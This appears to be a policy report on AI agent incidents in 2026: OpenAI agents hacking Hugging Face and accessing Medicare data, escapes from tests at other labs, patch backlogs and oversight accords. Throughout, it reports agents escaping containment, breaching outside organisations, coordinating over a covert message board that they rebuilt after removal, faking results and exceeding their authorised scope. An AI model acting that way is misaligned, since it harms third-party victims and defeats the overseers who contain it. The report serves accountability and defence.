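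OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR later fared worse with Anthropic, which cut most of the evidence METR found most informative about AI research. But METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement while drafting and editing. Investigators who need to be invited back have this problem even if nobody applies pressure. METR stood by its main claims.

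The investigation's scope limits what it can show about who was told. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR's report says OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. Both periods leave out the events in May and OpenAI's response after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so they do not independently confirm when OpenAI detected the attack or whom it told.

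Casar complained that six supervised days for "hand-picked investigators" were no substitute for releasing the logs. He is right that this access was limited, but full logs could expose Hugging Face's data or show other people how to repeat the attack. METR has since proposed a middle option, in which independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be allowed to run the models involved and study their training data.

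### The Medicare website

OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Its model had accessed non-public Medicare statistics while looking for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI said the model took no personal health records.

The dates are unusually well documented because emails about the breach became part of the parliamentary record. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on these emails to report that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, at least 29 days before it emailed the government. The article dates the breach to 19 June because it was already the next day in Australia.

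The Australian prime minister's office learned of OpenAI's email nine days after it arrived. The Australian government caused the delay, but OpenAI had made it more likely by writing to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company that gives a government's experts early access to its models knows whom to call there, but it may have no such contact in the other countries whose systems its agents can reach.

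Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches.

The risk that an early notice is wrong is a weak reason to wait four weeks. A mistaken notice can send a government's security staff looking for damage that isn't there, but with just the name of the website and the date, Australian officials could have started checking their own records in August.

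### Breaches by models under outside testing

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and went back as far as April. If one of the breaches happened that month, the public heard about it at least three months later. It is not known when each organisation heard, which matters more than when the public did.

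*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models escaped from tests that summer and hacked real organisations or websites. By 8 August NPR had reported that a Meta model had breached an outside firm because of an error in the closed environment used for security tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

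The Meta and Google cases involved Irregular, the private testing company that also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a contractor runs a test, it may have the records of what the agent did, while the developer knows the model and usually has more lawyers and government contacts. Their contract should specify which of them warns the victim and how soon, because otherwise each can reasonably assume that the other will do it.

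The involvement of an outside tester also shows a drawback of independent testing, which is a common remedy. Independent testing makes a company's claims easier to check, but another organisation then has to contain a dangerous model.

### The British government's own test runs

UK AISI had the same problem between 25 and 28 July, when it carried out 122 runs in which agents reached the live internet. The agents took 19 actions there that AISI had not authorised. OpenAI had published its first account of the Hugging Face attack four days before the runs began.

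The 19 actions affected about 16% of the runs if each took place in a different run, and a smaller share if one agent took several. An unsanctioned action could be anything from a minor breach of instructions to an attack on someone's website, so the number doesn't measure harm.

Testing agents online can be useful because they may behave differently when they can look things up or contact other services, which a sealed test range can't show. But the owners of the websites they visit have not agreed to take part. AISI was also in an awkward position when it came to reporting, because it ran the test and belongs to the government that would normally receive a warning about it. A government tester should answer the same questions a company would face about whom it had told.

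### Attacks on Canadian, EU and British bodies

In early December, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The report was one sentence in an article about AISI's Zero Energy test. The article did not date the attacks, identify the department or any AI model, or state whether the attackers got in.

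"AI-assisted" could mean that an agent ran the whole operation, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, or that a criminal used a chatbot to write a convincing email. The report establishes only that the attackers targeted three public bodies and made some use of AI. It is not evidence that criminals or hostile states already have a model like Astra. It also does not show whether any AI company noticed the attacks and warned the victims, which would be the most useful thing to know about the cooperation.

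### Pauses, a shelved model and the October guidance

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it. It also delayed some large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date for the biggest planned run.

On 20 September an agent in training again got past limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a longer list of restrictions, pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the Press Trust of India's account is right, the public heard about the September escape within five days, much sooner than in the Medicare case.

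On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clear example of test results stopping a release, but the reported reason was OpenAI's own tests rather than a finding by CAISI or UK AISI. OpenAI also lost little time, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

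The American government's fullest response came on 16 October, when CISA, the NSA and CAISI issued guidance on containing models under test. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject. Several of its recommendations fit what went wrong at OpenAI:

- Companies should have policies for when to shut down a test or take a model offline. In June, OpenAI's staff on call had advised that the test could continue.
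- Executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after learning the risks. In July, the leaders handling OpenAI's response did not know about the message board.
- Testers should search their systems for unauthorised communication and for ways an agent might keep its access. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing the first one.
- Companies should not rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems.

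The last recommendation would be the most expensive to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test, because there were too many records for people to read. METR had the same difficulty with the Hugging Face transcripts. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July did reach people, but OpenAI had no rule requiring those people to stop the test.

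The guidance also advises companies to let independent auditors examine their controls. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on small organisations such as METR and Redwood, and asked why they don't use established security companies. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, to check its main findings about Hugging Face. An incident of this kind calls for both security companies, which know more about tracing an intrusion, and organisations like METR and Redwood, which know more about why a model behaves as it does.

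All of this is voluntary, and a company that keeps quiet about an incident breaks no rule in the guidance.

### Why these cases give no rate

The dated cases are good evidence of where warnings are held up. At OpenAI in June and July, people saw the signs but didn't understand them or tell the right colleagues. In August the company understood the Medicare breach but waited to report it. Faster reporting rules would have helped with the Medicare breach, but would have done little about the Hugging Face incident unless they covered near-misses inside a company.

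These incidents can't show how long a typical delay is, because the cases with the longest delays are the last to become public. A count made at the beginning of August 2026 would have included Hugging Face but missed the Medicare breach, which had happened earlier. An average of the known delays is therefore probably too low, and it also leaves out every incident that nobody has discovered.

The total number of incidents is just as uncertain. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which a large developer's agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or made up results. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Some researchers at the AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer, according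 to Johnson. These figures count different things, so they don't contradict one another. One escape can affect many organisations, and an agent can fake a result without escaping.

More old cases will probably emerge. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and must search about 50 petabytes of data. If it announces 50 more breaches next year, that could mean its agents have become worse behaved or that it has searched more thoroughly.

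Calculating a rate also requires the number of tests in which something could have gone wrong, which companies seldom publish. METR's report gives a rough figure for one experiment, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most about 3.5% joined. The 700 were not independent failures, because the agents recruited and helped one another through a shared message board. Without it, most of them might never have heard of the plan, so another experiment could produce anywhere from no attackers to thousands.

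AISI's figure of 19 actions in 122 runs is closer to a usable rate because the number of runs is known, but it covers only seven models over four days, under conditions AISI chose. Casar asked OpenAI more generally how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. According to Casar, OpenAI's 31 August reply answered neither question.

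## Early access for defenders and the repair of vulnerabilities

Safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. AI companies therefore give early access to their strongest cyber models, with fewer restrictions, to organisations that maintain important software or run important networks. These organisations can then repair flaws before attackers get comparable models.

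This head start helps only if fixes are installed on systems in use before it ends. By autumn 2026, AI models had found far more flaws than people were known to have fixed.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes what happens after the model identifies a possible flaw in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. Staff check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers, who design and release a patch. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch, often after testing that it breaks nothing.

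By convention, whoever finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Companies that build on the software may get advance notice to prepare their own fixes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that these embargoes have no legal force, and at least two were broken in one week in October. One concerned a flaw called php2shell. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher published a reconstruction of the flaw before a patch existed, and attackers began trying to exploit it before most administrators knew about it.

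Anthropic's figures from May show where the work was piling up. They cover more than 1,000 open-source projects that it scanned itself:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

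The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request. The largest backlog was about 4,450 of the model's findings that nobody had yet checked or reported to maintainers. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 flaws but not yet reported them.

Faster reporting alone would not have solved the problem. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure is probably too low if it counts only finished patches, because it would leave out the slowest repairs, which were still under way.

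Companies repairing their own code can skip much of this. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a company's code and suggests fixes. In three weeks, its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

### Project Glasswing's members and results

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is the most informative because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

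On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over 15 countries, including more from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing had been running for nine weeks, so even a flaw that a partner reported on the first day would have been inside its 90-day period. Fable 5 had safeguards, so its release did not give attackers everything the partners had. The more important deadline for repairs is the arrival of a comparable model without such safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

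In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Glasswing's public record of findings in open-source software when the project was almost five months old. He counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, and he could not reconcile the two figures. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the total, although the total includes minor flaws and unchecked findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but he used Anthropic's published data.

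He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it had checked were real, because the company had withdrawn 245 of them, more than were marked as fixed. The data are inconclusive. If every reported finding that was still open proved valid, the rate would be about 90%, close to Anthropic's. Only about 45% of the resolved findings had ended in a fix, but withdrawing a bad report may take less time than repairing a real flaw, which would make the early results look worse than the final ones.

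The evidence that Claude overstates severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Headlines about thousands of "critical" flaws therefore likely overstate their severity, at least for open-source projects. The delays also wasted some effort, since maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

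The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, because they could show an attacker how to exploit it. That reason doesn't justify withholding the number of flaws each partner has fixed, which would tell an attacker very little.

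In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Such successes are hard to count because an attack that fails against a patched system may leave no trace.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI also gives different users different levels of access. After rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, it released the model in stages and restricted its cyber features. Organisations that want more access can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved members models for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red uses more advanced or non-public models for offensive testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

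On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that a limited number of Daybreak Red customers would get first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even ones Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and it is relying heavily on its choice of customers to keep GPT-6 Cyber safe.

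Customers must meet extra identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request is risky. OpenAI also trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to keep it within the limits of a task. Security teams need this as much as OpenAI does, because an agent testing one company's network could otherwise break into a supplier's.

OpenAI officials said GPT-6 had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and a critical one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. They said it had also written exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Johnson reports that the owners had patched them all. OpenAI was announcing selected successes, while Anthropic's ledger also lists unfinished work, so the results are not comparable with Glasswing's record, even though they look far better.

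OpenAI strained the trust of Daybreak's members that autumn when it told them it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. The company then said members could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data only to prevent misuse. Security researchers' sessions may contain details of unfixed flaws, so researchers have good reason to avoid the program if they are unsure who can see their data.

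### Governments and the guest list

In the spring, the White House opposed expanding Glasswing, but Anthropic says it worked closely with the US government for several weeks before the June expansion. Later that month, the Commerce Department partly lifted its controls on Mythos 5. The department's list of approved users covered American companies and agencies, so any foreign partners apparently had to wait longer.

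Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In June, FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had brought the heads of AI companies together with leaders of the country's largest banks.

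Federal agencies had less predictable access. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June. In July, a White House official said the government would use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in a project that the Defense Department was helping to run, despite that department's dispute with Anthropic.

Allied countries' access depends on decisions by American companies and officials. An organisation can lose access at the US government's request, as a telecommunications company reportedly did. It is still unclear whether allied governments can qualify as trusted partners under Executive Order 14409.

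### What Section 2 of the order requires

Section 2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, is about repairing American systems rather than testing models. It gave the Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise their cyber defence. Within the same period, CISA had to issue directives for civilian agencies, expand programmes that support AI-based defensive tools, and help other organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get such tools. The order allows these organisations access to covered frontier models "where appropriate".

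CISA acted quickly on the first task, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. The directive ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). If a flaw meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported.

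Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines. The directive doesn't bind companies, hospitals or local governments. It also excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Helping small operators is harder than ordering agencies to patch. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the order but said its success would depend on timely access for organisations of all sizes, including community banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026). The order sets a deadline for CISA's guidance but none for hospitals or water companies to have a tool, and it gives CISA no numerical target. A small utility may also need someone to operate the tool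 and act on the results.

Section 2 provides no new money. It tells the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, and it tells the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. CISA had already been short-staffed during a funding lapse that began in February, when only 888 of its 2,341 employees were working, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026). The agency later recalled the rest.

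### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for vulnerabilities

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators by 2 July. The clearinghouse was meant to prevent duplicate scans, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. On 14 July the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle, which uses "existing authorities and resources", and said it had already begun taking in reports.

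The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, and CISA and the Defense Department contribute. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's staff told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before they go to its CERT Coordination Center, which has long experience of handling disclosures. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything.

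Experts saw most value in the last steps of the process. The government knows which flaws hostile states are likely to use, so it can tell a developer what to patch first and a power company how to protect a machine it can't patch. A former CISA official said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that Gold Eagle might also help small operators learn about flaws they couldn't have found themselves.

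There were several objections:

- Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who reviewed Amazon's findings on Fable 5, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months.
- She also called a single store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target", because one successful break-in could reveal weaknesses in many products.
- Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that Congress had given this job to CISA, and that the administration should rebuild that agency. Others doubted that the Treasury had the necessary expertise or relationships.
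- Companies might not want to report flaws. A lawyer warned that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*.

Meanwhile, in the private sector, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and the security company Chainguard created Athena. Most researchers who find a flaw will probably still contact the software's maintainers first. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected people to turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw needed national coordination, which seems a sensible role for an organisation with few analysts.

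Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The White House would not name the participating companies at the launch, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). News reports up to early December gave no figures for Gold Eagle's staff, budget, members or completed patches. It was accepting reports, but the public could not tell whether it had sped up any repairs.

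Gold Eagle's political supervision was also changing. In November President Trump replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with Kirsten Davies, and the White House said it was reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). That month, intruders got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and others reached systems connected to the CIA and FBI, Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reported. Neither report connects the breaches to Gold Eagle. The Treasury did not explain how the intruders got into its systems, so its breach does not show whether the new patching rules work.

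### How fast organisations install patches

Organisations can take months to apply a patch after it is released. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service management providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites* reported that the Australian government's cyber agency had seen most exploitation within two weeks of a patch or advice being released, and some within 48 hours. On those figures, many organisations remain exposed throughout the period when attacks are most likely.

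AI bug hunting is giving administrators more patches to test before they install them. Microsoft credited it for the size of its October release, which fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities. The September release had fixed nearly 1,000, already about ten times the normal load. The previous edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) advised administrators to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that CISA had added to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities that year. This is the same approach as in CISA's directive, and it uses a small team's time far better than working through 1,400 patches in order.

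Sometimes attackers exploit a vulnerability before a patch exists. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, so an organisation that installed every patch immediately could still be exposed for a week.

This makes the NCSC's other advice at least as important as its call in December to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. After OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy, Peter Haigh told organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and to know who is responsible for every connected system. He said they should take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly, and be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running. He also recommended passkeys, better protection for administrator accounts and tested backups, as Infosecurity Magazine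 reported. Haigh admitted that none of this was new. Most of these measures work against flaws that no one has discovered yet, and organisations can take them without access to any AI model.

### Whether early access is fair

Early access favours organisations that are already strong. Anthropic looks for members whose failure could hurt enormous numbers of people, a criterion that a large cloud company meets more easily than a county hospital. The White House's involvement adds the risk that a company's political relationships will affect how soon it gets access. In June, when its programme had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

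Anthropic defended limiting early access to a small group, arguing in May that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would let almost anyone attack flawed software cheaply. Small organisations also benefit indirectly. If Microsoft or a group of volunteers uses a restricted model to repair a widely used program, a rural hospital gets the patch without using or paying for the model. But the patch works only once someone installs it, and it won't help with a badly configured network or with software written for that hospital alone.

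The argument for restricting access is weaker where public models can do the same work. Anthropic says many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos from small defenders does little to protect them.

On balance, it makes sense to give the strongest models first to the people who maintain the most widely used software, because one repair can protect millions of others. Adding members who only find flaws would do less good while thousands of findings remain unchecked. Money for analysts and volunteer maintainers would help more, as would technicians for the hospitals and water companies that cannot install patches quickly on their own.

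## Voluntary accord, outside audits or law

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest American AI companies promised to let outsiders check how they control their models. No law required these promises. The European Union and some American states have laws that carry fines, but those laws mostly require companies to assess their own models and report what they find.

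### Evaluators with desks and badges

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on safety standards and the pace of progress, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei thought the second would need an exemption from American antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing to slow down together.

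Under his proposal, evaluators from groups such as METR would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to staff directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, unlike METR's six days at OpenAI that summer.

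Amodei's reason for offering evaluators employee-like access was that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called such access "a great idea" and promised that his company would provide it too, with details to follow.

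Amodei compared the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers and report to a public authority, so a bank can't remove them for finding something embarrassing. His proposal gives evaluators no such powers. They work inside Anthropic or OpenAI because the company wants them there, and the pledge doesn't oblige them to tell any government what they learn.

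Anthropic made cuts to METR's report on its research, which was published after the pledge. These cuts show how much a company can withhold as commercially sensitive without clearly breaking Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings. Confidentiality agreements also limit what evaluators can disclose. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that researchers may publicise some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but cannot discuss other parts of their work (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

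### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Amazon did not sign, nor did Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI.

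The two-page accord describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
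- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The third and fourth layers add to the promises of 2023, in which companies agreed to have outsiders attack their models. Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work, including the monitoring that failed at OpenAI in June and July. Directors who have read a critical report also find it harder to claim later that they were not told about the problems.

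But the accord is weaker than Amodei's pledge in most other ways. It doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An auditor could therefore report a serious finding to the company's board without the government that arranged the accord hearing of it.

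Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its four steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Breaking it might still have legal consequences if a company deceives consumers, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against that. A company that advertised an outside auditor it didn't have would be taking a risk, but one that hired an undemanding auditor and ignored the report would probably be safe.

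Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Even Amodei, standing with the president, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

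### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

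The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

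Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. That would fill a gap, since OpenAI has never named the agencies it told about Hugging Face. The leaders warned companies that week that "delayed notification" and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic model in testing that had submitted visa applications.

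It is unclear what the task force would do to a company that reported late. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. It would have to rely on an agency that does, such as Ferguson's commission or the Commerce Department, which used export controls in June.

The membership is odd for a group concerned with cybersecurity. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen", although one of the task force's jobs is to coordinate with operators of critical infrastructure, who already deal with CISA. The agency did help write the guidance on containing models under test that was published the day after the task force's first meeting, but an agency that only contributes guidance has less influence than a member over what companies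 must report and to whom.

Clayton may let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises one such organisation, FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law for AI, companies would join voluntarily, and an expelled company could go on training models.

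### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The White House statement, which CNA quotes, gives the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

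With these dates, outsiders can tell if a company has done nothing. On January 1, a journalist or senator can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be some evidence that the company has not acted.

The order of the steps is less reassuring, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will check. The board committee may then hold its first meeting when the auditor has had a few weeks with the company and perhaps only days with the final standards. At that point, the committee can confirm that people and procedures exist, but it can hardly establish that the controls would stop an agent from escaping.

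The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Without a common standard, each auditor can pass the company that pays it, and outsiders cannot compare the results. Competitors who write the standard together also face the antitrust problem that Amodei raised, and the accord cannot exempt them because it has no legal force.

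It is also unclear who in government will follow this up. Clayton was to run the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but Trump replaced Cairncross in November.

### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers. Companies must test general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models, and the tests must include attacks on the models. Companies must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, including about a company's security practices. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and require the company to provide access. It can also order a company to restrict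 a model or withdraw it from the European market.

No American official has an equivalent set of powers designed for AI. But the Commission has less experience than the British and American institutes, which have been testing unreleased models since 2024 with the companies' help. The power to demand access is of limited use if staff don't know which tests to try.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They don't have to hire an evaluator or give the state a model to test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Lawfare notes that startups dispute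 whether such thresholds spare them the costs of compliance.

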